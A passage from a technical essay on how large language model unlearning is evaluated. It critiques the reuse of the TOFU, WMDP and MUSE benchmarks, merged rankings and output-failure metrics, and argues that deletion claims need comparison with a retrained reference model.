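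Bean and colleagues give an example of test material that loses validity when a benchmark borrows it. The AIME, a mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with on paper. A benchmark made of AIME problems therefore can't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, and 42.6% of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from earlier ones. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues advise people who reuse a dataset to analyse its strengths and limits, compare results on the old and new versions, and explain how their changes improve validity. This advice is for people building a new benchmark from old data, but it applies at least as well to people who use an unchanged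 benchmark to support a new claim. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

The problem is older than unlearning. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) surveyed criticism of how machine learning researchers collect and use datasets. In several of the studies they describe, researchers removed part of the input from reading and reasoning tests, so that a person could do little more than guess. Models trained on what was left still did quite well. A model could get high scores on these tests by picking up accidental cues in the data, even though such scores had seemed to show language understanding.

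### Most of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks

*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the tests used in the 72 papers from 2024 in Awesome LLM Unlearning, a public reading list on GitHub. Of these papers, 82% used one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

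Almost half of the papers on the list used at least one of the five most popular forget sets, and those papers received over 80% of all citations to papers on the list. The five were TOFU, WMDP, Who's Harry Potter, a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and a set of 20,000 passages that are easy to extract from models trained on them. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages depend on what the list's curators chose to include. They accessed the list in September 2024, too early to show how many researchers would adopt MUSE, which had come out in July.

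Later sources suggest that researchers still rely on a few benchmarks, now including MUSE. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and compared 18 benchmarks. But *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) named TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the most cited and used, and *K-Bench* (2026) describes the same three as dominating current evaluation. TOFU and MUSE test data deletion, and WMDP tests capability reduction.

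The people who built these benchmarks warned users about their limits. Li and colleagues, for example, wrote that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues found four papers that tested unlearning on WMDP alone, and many more that added only one or two other datasets. They report that most papers cite the benchmarks uncritically as measures of success. They partly blame the warnings, which contain general cautions but no guidance on what readers may conclude.

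Benchmark reuse here means using a benchmark to support a claim about a goal other than the one it was designed for. Relying on a single test is a different fault. A paper about safeguards against misuse that tests only on WMDP has limited evidence, but that evidence is still about misuse. Benchmark reuse happens in at least four ways.

### Keeping the questions and dropping the reference

TOFU's main score compares an unlearned model with a retrained reference. Yoon and colleagues say that Yuan and colleagues (2025) and Wuerkaixi and colleagues (2025) used TOFU without that reference and judged forgetting by whether the model failed to reproduce the right answers. Such a score, which Yoon and colleagues call an output-failure metric, counts any failure to give the right answer as forgetting, whatever the cause.

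The change turns a test of data deletion into a test of output suppression, although the dataset and its name stay the same. Yoon and colleagues describe a resulting feedback loop in which methods designed to block answers have an advantage on the test, so "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable blocking.

Researchers often stop using a retrained model as the reference because retraining a large language model costs too much. Qiu and colleagues give this reason and add that outsiders lack the training data. They accept that unlearning has traditionally meant behaving like the retrained model, but for these reasons they restate the goal as no longer memorizing the content of the forget set while preserving everything else. The two goals differ whenever a retrained model could still work out some of that content from other sources. Cost is a weak reason on TOFU, where retraining takes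 only a short fine-tuning run.

A metric can also keep its name while its meaning changes. In the TOFU paper, the truth ratio has no target value of its own, and what matters is whether it matches the retrained reference's. Dorna and colleagues needed a measure of how much a model still knows, so they redefined it as

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + P(\text{wrong})},$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of a paraphrased right answer and of a wrong one. In their overall score for forgetting, lower values are better. Take the earlier example of the invented author's genre. Before unlearning, the right answer was at 0.60 and the wrong ones at 0.30, which gives 0.67. After some unlearning, with 0.40 and 0.38, the value is 0.51. After too much, with 0.10 and 0.30, it is 0.25. The last model actively prefers wrong answers, which TOFU's original test would probably detect as a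 departure from the reference, but here it has the best score of the three. Dorna and colleagues explain the change and measure closeness to the reference separately. Someone who copies only the truth ratio from their results would lose that check.

### Using a test of one goal as evidence for another

WMDP and MUSE test different things. WMDP specifies no documents to delete, and nobody can compute a privacy leakage score for it without a retrained model. Yet some papers treat the main benchmarks as steps on a single scale, which implies that a method that does well on WMDP has passed the hardest test of the same ability. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), for example, introduces TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as scenarios "of increasing complexity and real-world relevance", though it also notes that WMDP targets a whole field rather than specific documents.

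The mismatch can also arise between a paper's argument and its experiment. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) introduces PINT, which trains a model so that its internal activations reveal as little as possible about the next token of a forget-set text. The paper argues that the method should work on very large models because these memorize the most training data and cost the most to retrain, which is an argument about data deletion. But it tests this on a 70-billion-parameter model using WMDP's cybersecurity questions. PINT lowered the model's accuracy on those questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, and its MMLU score by only 0.2 points.

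This is good evidence that PINT can lower multiple-choice accuracy in a large model without much damage to general knowledge, and Shkabrii and colleagues conclude little more than that. Their stated motive is to avoid the cost of retraining, but the experiment can't show whether the large model resembles one that never saw the forget set. It therefore doesn't test whether PINT can replace retraining at that size.

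*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a different aim, to stop sensitive and harmful outputs. Its method calculates a number called energy from the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens. Low energy means the model has a confident answer. Training raises the energy on forget-set questions, and the model refuses to answer when the energy exceeds a threshold. The paper tests the method on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE.

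WMDP is relevant to concerns about harmful content. TOFU's questions cover only the birthplaces, parents and books of invented authors, so a refusal there shows only that the method recognises the questions it was trained to recognise. The refusal isn't evidence of data deletion either, because a model retrained without the data would usually make up an answer instead of refusing.

Even critics of the benchmarks sometimes treat them all as tests of the same thing. *K-Bench* objects that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP each observe one output channel and count unlearning as successful once that channel no longer leaks. The objection applies to WMDP's accuracy score and MUSE's question-answering score, but not to TOFU's forget quality. Forget quality, as *K-Bench* itself correctly describes it, compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set, so a model that leaks nothing can still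 fail badly.

Evidence for one goal can sometimes support another, but often in only one direction. If a model closely matches a reference model trained without a particular novel, it will probably not recite long passages from that novel, unless they also appear elsewhere in the training data. But a model that never recites the novel doesn't necessarily match the reference model, because it may be blocking the passages or may have lost the ability to write coherent text.

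### Scoring filters as if they had changed the model

Thaker and colleagues built a deliberately simple "solution" to TOFU. Almost every question-answer pair in the dataset mentions the author's full name, so their program searches the question and the model's answer for the name of any author in the forget set. If it finds one, it replaces the answer with an apology, without changing the model's weights.

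The filter refused 100% of the forget questions in the 1 and 5 percent sets, and 99.7% in the 10 percent set, where one question-answer pair contains only an author's surname. It preserved every correct answer about the retained authors. It also did not worsen answers to questions about real authors and world facts, none of which mention the invented names. In practice, however, people share names, and users can ask about someone without naming them.

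The filter fails by TOFU's own standard. Thaker and colleagues point out that a fixed refusal doesn't match what a retrained model would say, and that the truth ratio becomes undefined because the filtered system assigns zero probability to any answer containing the name. The filter looks perfect only if evaluators count refusals instead of comparing its answers with a retrained model's.

The second case they describe was unintentional. In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), a method that trains a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten material. When the classifier flags a question, ECO distorts the numerical representation of it that the model receives, which makes a correct answer less likely. Liu and colleagues claimed the best results so far on TOFU, WMDP and two other datasets.

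For WMDP, however, the ECO paper used a classifier trained on the benchmark's questions instead of the documents that Li and colleagues supply for unlearning. The evaluation software puts a standard sentence naming the topic before each question. The topic names of the retained questions generally contained the word "college", while those of the WMDP questions did not. Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier in the first version of the ECO paper had learned this difference and sorted the questions perfectly. Without the added sentence, its accuracy dropped to 37%, worse than guessing.

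A classifier can do fairly well on WMDP without that shortcut. Thaker and colleagues trained one on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. With the classifier in place, biology accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.7%, close to the 31.2% that Li and colleagues reported for RMU on the full set. The classifier did much worse on cybersecurity, where accuracy was 39.8% against RMU's 28.2%. But it did far less damage to virology, a neighbouring MMLU subject, where accuracy was 49.4% against RMU's 25.9%. When they trained the classifier on WMDP's documents instead, it recognised the questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look so different from multiple-choice questions.

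If users can reach a model only through a company's own service, a good filter may reduce what they can get from it with less effort than changing the weights would take. But a person who downloads the model can leave the filter out, and a WMDP score obtained with the filter in place would not measure what that person can get.

A more ambitious case comes from Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*. Their method also leaves the large model alone, but it tries to imitate the retrained reference instead of refusing. It runs two small models alongside the large one. On TOFU, one small model has trained on everything and the other only on the retain set. For each possible next token $x$, the method adjusts the large model's raw score $\ell_P(x)$ by the difference between the small models' scores:

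$$\hat{\ell}(x) = \ell_P(x) + \alpha\,[\ell_q(x) - \ell_p(x)],$$

where $p$ is the small model that saw the forget set, $q$ is the one that did not, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's probability for the token by $(q/p)^{\alpha}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the large model gives a probability of 0.6 to "florist" as the occupation of an invented author's father. The small model that saw the forget set gives it 0.5, and the other gives it 0.05. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "florist" falls to about 0.07, assuming that the small models differ on all other words in the same proportion.

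Merchant and Levy ran all their tests through OpenUnlearning and compared the results with the retrained model. In their checks for unlearning too much or too little, a broad range of settings gave results statistically indistinguishable from the retrained model's on both TOFU and MUSE. The method did less well at stopping word-for-word reproduction on MUSE. A second version lowers the scores of the tokens on which the small models disagree most. Merchant and Levy didn't set those tokens' probabilities to zero because that would have made the privacy scores meaningless, just as the keyword filter did to the truth ratio.

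These results support the claim that the three models together behave much like a retrained model on these prompts, which is a much stronger claim than could be made for the keyword filter. But the large model still contains everything it learned, and anyone with access to it can run it alone. Merchant and Levy partly address this by training the large model to imitate the three-model system, so that the small models are no longer needed. The resulting model kept most of the improvement, and when they sampled many answers to each question, it leaked no more than the retrained model. This training changed the large model's weights, but TOFU and MUSE still tested only its outputs and the probabilities behind them.

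### Merging different goals into one ranking

Yang and colleagues summarise their results as average gains of 24.57% on Llama models and 33.27% on Qwen models over TOFU, WMDP and MUSE. The metrics behind this average have different units and targets. Multiple-choice accuracy should fall to chance, while a privacy score should match a retrained model's. A reader can't tell from the average alone whether the method got better at deletion, at reducing hazardous knowledge, or at both.

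OpenUnlearning shows how much a ranking depends on which scores it includes, even within one benchmark. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, using a ranking procedure from a 2025 unlearning competition. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on forgetting, privacy and utility, then ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of the three scores. The forgetting score rises as the model shows less knowledge of the forget set, without comparing it to a reference model. The privacy score uses membership inference and rises as the model gets closer to the retrained reference model. In an appendix, they repeated the ranking without the privacy score.

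| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Mean with privacy | Mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the version from before unlearning. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO ranked first of the eight methods and GradDiff last when the mean score included privacy. Removing privacy from the mean moved GradDiff to first and SimNPO to sixth.

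The retrained reference, which is the model that data deletion is supposed to imitate, has a forgetting score of only 0.31 because it can still guess some of the wording. The harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores is 0.47, which places it below six of the eight methods. (Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 in both rankings, which is the value when privacy is included.) This ranking makes no sense for data deletion, but it is reasonable for output suppression, since GradDiff does stop the model from giving the right answers and keeps most of its utility.

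Dorna and colleagues tuned every method on forgetting and utility alone, because developers normally have no retrained model to tune against. This probably led to settings that make some methods forget too much, so GradDiff's privacy score might improve with different tuning. They don't claim that their ranking procedure is ideal, and they released the models so that others can try different procedures.

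### Why researchers reuse benchmarks, and the case for it

Sometimes no suitable benchmark exists. Shkabrii and colleagues say that real requests may differ from their tests and that they can only evaluate settings that have benchmarks. Building a new benchmark is expensive; WMDP's questions cost more than $200,000. A new benchmark also has no earlier results to compare with, so a paper that uses one can't easily show that its method beats older methods.

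Shared software makes the established benchmarks even easier to choose. Before OpenUnlearning appeared in March 2025, each benchmark had its own code, and researchers often tested a new method on only one because adapting it to the others took so much work. OpenUnlearning began with TOFU and MUSE and later added WMDP, so a researcher can now write a method once and run it on all three. The toolkit had nine unlearning methods when Dorna and colleagues described it, and *K-Bench* counts 13. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) uses it to report results on all three benchmarks, and Shkabrii and colleagues built their code on it.

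Dorna and colleagues found that NPO had one implementation for TOFU and another for MUSE, and that Li and colleagues had introduced RMU only for WMDP. Two papers could disagree about a method because they had run different versions of it. A common implementation removes that source of confusion, and common tests let readers compare methods that different groups developed years apart.

Moving metrics between benchmarks can also improve a test. Dorna and colleagues brought MUSE's privacy leakage score to TOFU. The score required a holdout set that no model had seen, so they generated new invented authors with the same prompts and GPT-4 version that Maini and colleagues had used. They also warn that some metrics don't suit other benchmarks. MUSE's question-answering score works with short answers, often one word, but TOFU's answers are full sentences, where word overlap partly rewards familiar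 phrasing.

A suite can cover several goals as long as each score has its own target. Shkabrii and colleagues compared PINT with six other methods on eight benchmarks. The target was a retrained model's score for TOFU and MUSE, and the 25% expected from guessing for WMDP. They also planted random noise in some training data, where the target was for a statistical test to no longer detect the noise. They tried about 2,400 settings and drew a curve for each method showing how much utility remains at each level of forgetting. The area under the curve is 1 if a method reaches the target with no loss of utility.

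They did average the scores across these areas, and PINT got 0.95, while no other method got more than 0.90. They also published the results for each area, which are more informative. On the planted noise, PINT reached the target while keeping 91% of the model's utility, compared with 63% for the best alternative. A newspaper publisher who read only the average would not learn that, on news articles, the model lost at least a third of its utility under every method, including PINT, before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as the retrained model.

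## What would show that the influence of training data is gone?

Claiming that a model has lost the influence of some training data means claiming that it now behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. Nobody can check this from the unlearned model alone. Yoon and colleagues therefore argue that a deletion claim needs a comparison with a retrained reference, a second model trained without the data. Researchers without one should name and justify a substitute, or make a smaller claim, such as that the model no longer discloses the material.

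### Why no score is good in itself

Suppose a developer has to remove the influence of some photographs from a classifier that recognises ten kinds of object. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that the right accuracy on the deleted photographs depends on which ones they are. If they are all the pictures of frogs, a classifier retrained without them has never learned the category and gets every one wrong. If they are a random sample, it gets most of them right, because the remaining pictures taught it the same things. If they are pictures that the original classifier got wrong, nobody can predict how accurate the retrained one will be on them.

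The same is true of text. For example, a test could ask 40 questions about two invented authors, as in TOFU's smallest forget set, and score each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with the correct answer. The average scores below are made up.

| Model | Average overlap with the correct answer | Difference from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Retrained without the two authors | 0.38 | 0 |
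| Trained to refuse | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Unlearned by some other method | 0.44 | 0.06 |

The retrained model has an overlap of 0.38 just by guessing, so a score below that isn't evidence of better forgetting. The model in the last row comes closest to 0.38 and is the better candidate for a deletion claim. The refusing model, whose overlap is much lower, is the better candidate for a claim of output suppression.

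An average close to the reference's isn't enough to show that the training data's influence is gone. Suppose a fifth model recites 15 of the 40 answers almost perfectly (scoring 0.95 on each) and refuses the other 25 (scoring 0.03 on each). Its average is 0.375, closer to the reference's than any other model's, but it still remembers more than a third of the answers it was supposed to forget.

### What a two-sample test can establish

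A two-sample test can distinguish the fifth model from the retrained one because it compares all the scores, not just their averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which TOFU uses for its forget quality, compares the share of each model's scores that lie below a given value and finds the largest gap $D$ across all values. Suppose the retrained model's 40 scores all fall between 0.2 and 0.6. None of them are below 0.1, but 25 of the fifth model's scores are, so $D$ is at least 0.625 and the p-value is below one in a million.

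A high p-value, on the other hand, may mean very little when there are few questions. Setting the formula for forget quality, $p = 2e^{-nD^2}$, equal to 0.05 and solving for $D$ gives the smallest gap that the test can detect at the usual threshold:

$$D_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions per model. TOFU's three forget sets have 40, 200 and 400 questions, so the gap must exceed about 0.30, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

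Suppose an unlearned model retains one answer in five and otherwise answers just like the reference model. The gap would be about 0.20. With 40 questions, the p-value is 0.40, which easily passes on TOFU. With 400 questions, it is about 0.0000002. The model retains the same share of answers in both cases, but only the larger test can detect it.

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 on TOFU's smallest set. The formula above is inaccurate for p-values this close to 1, but the full test with 40 questions gives 0.99 at an observed gap of about 0.10. An observed gap of that size doesn't rule out a true gap of 0.20, which a model that retained one answer in five could produce. The evidence is probably even weaker because the 40 questions concern only two authors, and a model that retains one fact about an author is likely to retain others.

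Adding questions solves this problem, but a large enough test will also detect the slight differences between two models retrained on the same data with different random seeds. So it makes more sense to measure the gap between the unlearned and retrained models than to test whether one exists. A paper could set a tolerance in advance, perhaps based on how much several retrained models differ from one another, and then show that the unlearned model's gap is smaller, allowing for sampling error.

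The test also pools the questions, so if a model retains too much information about one author and too little about another, the two errors can cancel out.

### Comparing everything a model might answer

Forget quality scores a model on a few prepared answers per question, and the score depends heavily on which answers are used. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B with TOFU's 1 percent forget set. This improved the logarithm of the p-value, where zero is ideal, from −20.73 to −5.03. When they replaced the paraphrased right answers with the original ones from the training data, it dropped to −31.05. The unlearned model still recited some of those originals word for word, including that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The test result was still correct, since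 −5.03 is a clear failure at the 5 percent level. It would mislead only readers who took the improvement to mean that the model had forgotten most of the material.

Cho and colleagues' alternative, FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), needs no prepared answers. For each question $c$, both models generate 100 answers, and each model then calculates how probable it finds the other's. The score is

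$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid c)}{p_u(x\mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x\mid c)}{p_r(x\mid c)}\right],$$

where $p_r$ is the retrained model's probability for an answer, $p_u$ is the unlearned model's, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over generated answers. The first term is large if the unlearned model finds the retrained model's natural guesses improbable. The second is large if the unlearned model produces things that the retrained model would hardly ever write.

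Suppose a retrained model is asked what an invented author's father does, and it answers "dermatologist" 60% of the time and "dietitian" 40%. An unlearned model that gives those answers 90% and 10% of the time has a FADE score of about 0.54. If the unlearned model instead refuses 99% of the time, while the retrained model would refuse once in 10,000, the score is about 14.

Even models retrained with different seeds don't match perfectly, so Cho and colleagues trained three and used the distance between them as a realistic target. They then tested five methods for unlearning 1, 5 and 10 percent of the fictitious authors in TOFU. None came near the target. NPO and a method that trains the model to prefer refusals levelled off far from it. Gradient ascent, with or without ordinary training on the retain set, moved the model further away as unlearning went on. The fifth method, inverted hinge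 loss, had nearly ideal forget quality on the 10 percent set and kept the model's utility, but the model's most probable answer to one forget question was the word "the" repeated.

For that question, about the job of one author's father, the retrained models gave plausible answers, such as a videographer, a dermatologist in Taipei or a massage therapist. The three retrained models gave the videographer answer probabilities of about 0.30, 0.06 and 0.002, while all five unlearned models gave it less than one in a million. The comparison between seeds is needed because the retrained models vary this much.

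Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators. When prompted for "Van Gogh style", a model retrained without any Van Gogh pictures drew in a consistent but wrong style. Models treated with two popular unlearning methods produced pictures with hardly any style. A classifier that looked for Van Gogh's style gave the two methods scores of 98% and 100% for removing it, although anyone who tried a few painters' names could tell which one the developer had removed.

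These results are strong evidence that the five methods, at standard settings, don't reproduce a retrained model's behaviour on TOFU. They are weaker evidence of how close each method could get, because Cho and colleagues did not tune any of them to lower FADE. FADE also has no upper limit, so a few questions on which a model breaks down can dominate the average, and it covers only the prompts included in the test.

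### Is the retrained model the right standard?

The retrained models in Cho and colleagues' experiment all made things up. Such behavior is a strange goal for a company, and a person who asks for deletion may like it even less. The man in noyb's complaint, for example, objected to a wrong date of birth, and a model retrained without his data might give another wrong date.

Yoon and colleagues accept this but reply that deletion was never meant to guarantee accuracy. If the missing documents were the model's only source, their absence causes it to guess. A company that also wants the model to say "I don't know" can train it to do so, but that is a decision about what the model should say and needs a separate test. Their reply seems right to me as a matter of definition, though they concede that many people who ask for deletion want something else.

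A retrained model can also still answer correctly because it learned the same fact from a document that nobody asked to delete. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this case. It describes 120 invented professors in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has another 12 of its own. The forget set is one whole document. A model that has properly unlearned it should lose that document's wording and the 12 professors found only there, but keep the 60 shared ones.

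The retrained reference does almost exactly that. Jeung and colleagues compared it with nine versions of existing unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. The table shows results for four of the nine.

| Model | Facts found only in the deleted document | Facts shared with other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 |
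| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 27.5 | 33.5 |

Task arithmetic here means gradient ascent on the most memorised passages, followed by subtracting the weight change caused by training on the document. Like the other methods, it removed too little of the information unique to the document and too much of the information that also appeared elsewhere. The amount of damage depends partly on when the unlearning stops. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run once the score on facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70, so every method had done some damage by then.

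With the 72 professors in the deleted document weighted equally, the retrained model averages about 83 and task arithmetic about 33. A benchmark that had no reference and counted lower scores as better would rank task arithmetic far above the retrained model, and would score perfect deletion as an almost complete failure.

A retrained reference is a poor standard when the developer wants to remove an effect but knows only some of the data that caused it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough to undo the harm. Another method removed one type of manipulation using only 10% of the manipulated examples. It did better than the retrained model by departing from it. That departure is useful for repairing a model, but it isn't evidence of deletion.

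### Abilities that outlast the examples

The tests so far cover the deleted material itself. But training on a set of examples can also teach a model things that appear in none of them, which Yoon and colleagues call derived capabilities.

In the main example, a company trains a model on step-by-step math solutions written by a competitor's model, whose terms of use forbid this, and later has to delete them. The original model solves 62% of new problems, and a model retrained without the solutions solves 41%. The company trains the original model to refuse every problem in the deleted set. It then scores zero on those problems but still solves 61% of new ones. The unlearning is perfect by most output-failure metrics, but the company has kept nearly all the benefit of the data.

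Under the retraining standard, the unlearned model's score should fall to about 41%. Yoon and colleagues admit that this is uncomfortable, since developers generally want to keep such abilities. They argue that a method designed to keep an ability gained from the forget set may be useful but does not delete the data's influence. If the retrained model also solves 62%, then training on the solutions had no measurable effect on the score, and unlearning should not change it.

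The percentages in this example are invented, and Yoon and colleagues report no experiment on it. For measurements, they point to data poisoning, where someone alters a few training examples to change how the model behaves. Poisoning is a good test of unlearning because the researchers know exactly which examples changed the model's behavior and how. If unlearning those examples works, the change should disappear.

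Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods in this way. They used GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive, and an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures. In the main experiments they altered 1.5% of the training examples. Some alterations lowered overall accuracy, some caused mistakes on particular inputs, and some added faint random noise that did no harm but left a trace in the model that a statistical test could find. Each method received the full list of altered examples and could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

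No method removed all the effects of the altered training data. In one experiment, 1,250 altered pictures had reduced a classifier's accuracy to 69.62%, compared with 89.24% for one retrained without them. Continuing to train on the clean pictures raised accuracy to 86.69%. Retraining only the last layers from scratch left it at 43.26%, and gradient ascent left it at 10%, no better than guessing.

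Despite its earlier success, continued training usually failed to remove the mistakes on particular inputs or the traces of noise. Gradient ascent showed the opposite pattern on the image classifier, reducing both, but it brought no similar improvement on GPT-2. A method that passes one such test may therefore fail another, even on the same model.

Membership inference, the usual test for leftover influence, missed most of it. Most of the methods did well when Pawelczyk and colleagues ran a standard version of that test, but the noise test, at the same rate of false alarms, showed that no method had fully removed the examples. The noise test also takes little compute because it needs only one trained model, while the more accurate kinds of membership inference can require hundreds.

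Poisoned examples may be unusually hard to unlearn. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that these examples push a model further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that training on clean data doesn't correct. They found support for this in simple linear models, so it remains a hypothesis for large networks. If the hypothesis is right, their results overstate how badly the unlearning methods would do on ordinary records. The results would still count against any claim that a method matches retraining for whatever data someone asks to delete. A method can pass the test, as PINT's result on planted noise showed.

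### Influence on text nobody listed

In most real cases, no one knows in advance what a forget set has taught a model. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, tried to find out automatically. They trained a copy of the original model further on the forget set and looked for new sentences that this made more probable. They kept the fluent ones that the model represents internally in a very different way from the forget set. They then checked whether common unlearning scores were the same on these sentences as on the forget set.

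They did this for 18 unlearned models, made from three language models, three forget sets (a fantasy novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biology documents) and two methods, NPO and RMU. Seven scores for each model gave 126 comparisons. In 61.1% of them, the averages on the two sets of text differed by more than half a standard deviation, mostly with the new sentences less forgotten. The differences were largest for the novel, ranging from 0.90 to 2.16 standard deviations for Llama-3 after NPO. They were often small for the toxic comments, and on the biology documents one of the seven scores differed in the opposite direction for every model and method.

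This is good evidence that a score on the listed examples doesn't predict the score on related text. It is weaker evidence that the influence of the forget set remains, because Jia and colleagues didn't compare their results with a retrained model. They thought retraining would take too much compute, and they had a different goal, which was to remove all knowledge that a model could derive from the forget set. A model that never saw the novel might also assign fairly high probability to many of the new sentences, since a language model wrote them.

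Their opening experiment has the same difficulty. They trained a model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then unlearned one novel. According to a membership score, the more the fan fiction differed from that novel in the model's internal representations, the less it had been forgotten. For data deletion, some remaining familiarity with the fan fiction is correct, though a publisher might well call it a failure. The fan fiction was not part of the deletion request, and a model retrained without the novel would still have been trained on it. Only such a retrained model could show how much familiarity should remain.

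### When nobody can afford to retrain

The practical objection to all this is cost, since retraining a leading model to check one deletion would defeat the purpose of unlearning. In the slides for their conference talk, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) concede that retraining is expensive and that nobody can check indistinguishability directly, but they deny that this justifies calling an easier goal "machine unlearning".

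Companies could spread the cost of retraining by collecting deletion requests and retraining periodically for all of them. Bogen and colleagues mention this option but add that a company might still have to retrain the same model many times. For researchers, who want to find out whether a method works at all, a proxy reference is often enough. Yoon and colleagues list three kinds but don't test how well any of them predicts the result of a full retraining.

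| Proxy reference | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat only the fine-tuning stage, without the forget set | Deletion of data that entered the model in that stage | Deletion of anything learned in pretraining |
| Retrain a smaller model with and without the forget set | Whether the method matches retraining at that size | Whether it still does at full size |
| Use a checkpoint saved before the forget set came in | What the model could do before it saw the data | What it would have learned from all the other data since then |

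Repeating the fine-tuning, as TOFU and MUSE do, is by far the best of these when it applies. The developer has to start from the same checkpoint and repeat any later stages, because, as Yu and colleagues showed, the order of training affects the outcome. Its weakness is that most complaints concern pretraining data.

Smaller models are affordable to retrain, and if a method fails to match retraining on a small model, there is little reason to think it works on a large one. Success on a small model is harder to extrapolate, because larger models tend to memorise more of their training data. A small model also cannot supply the target scores for a large one, because the large model guesses better and has learned more from other sources.

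If the developer kept a checkpoint from before training on the forget set, it can serve as a comparison without further training. But the model also trained on other data after that checkpoint. If the checkpoint scores 41% on new mathematics problems and the final model scores 62%, the solutions in the forget set may account for all of the difference or almost none of it. An early checkpoint is therefore most useful when the forget set was introduced late in training, in one block, and has no near-copies in the earlier data.

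Some researchers want to do without a reference. *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that examples used together to train a model leave related traces in its internal activations. Its test splits the forget set into two random halves and measures the statistical dependence between the model's activations on each. It does the same for data known to be in the training set and data known to be outside it, then checks which the forget set resembles more.

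On retrained image classifiers, where the right answer was known, the test worked very well in some settings and no better than chance in others. Larger samples and longer training improved the results. The test was then applied to classifiers from four unlearning methods, using 100 samples from the forget set each time. For a retrained model, 87% of the samples looked like data it had not been trained on. For the Unroll method, only 3% did, although a standard membership inference test had given Unroll and the retrained model the same result.

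Detecting that is useful, but passing the test is not enough to establish deletion. Another method, which trains the model on random labels for the forget set, reached 84%, almost as good as retraining. But its accuracy on the forget set was 98.63%, compared with 93.25% for the retrained reference model, a difference that the reference-free test largely missed.

Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers and one image generator, but no language models. A model can pass their test because it is damaged in general, not because it has unlearned the data. An outsider would also need the developer to supply data that was certainly in the training set. For now, the test is better for detecting failed deletions than for confirming successful ones.

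### How to test a deletion claim

Yoon and colleagues' recommendations amount to an experimental design. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on a large collection of fiction that includes the novelist's books and now claims to have deleted them.

The developer first needs a reference, which here would be the same starting model fine-tuned in the same way on the collection without her books. The developer has to report how they made it, including which texts they left out and whether those included excerpts and near-copies, because each choice produces a different reference. Training several references with different seeds shows how much variation to expect from chance alone.

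The next step is to measure the distance between the unlearned model and the reference model. The tests should include prompts from her books, paraphrased questions, requests to continue a passage, and membership inference. Each distance should be reported with its sampling error and with the distance between two reference models. If the developer tests whether further training brings the books back, the reference model should go through the same training. Any model can learn a novel by training on it, so the evidence of leftover influence would be that the unlearned model learns it faster than the reference model does.

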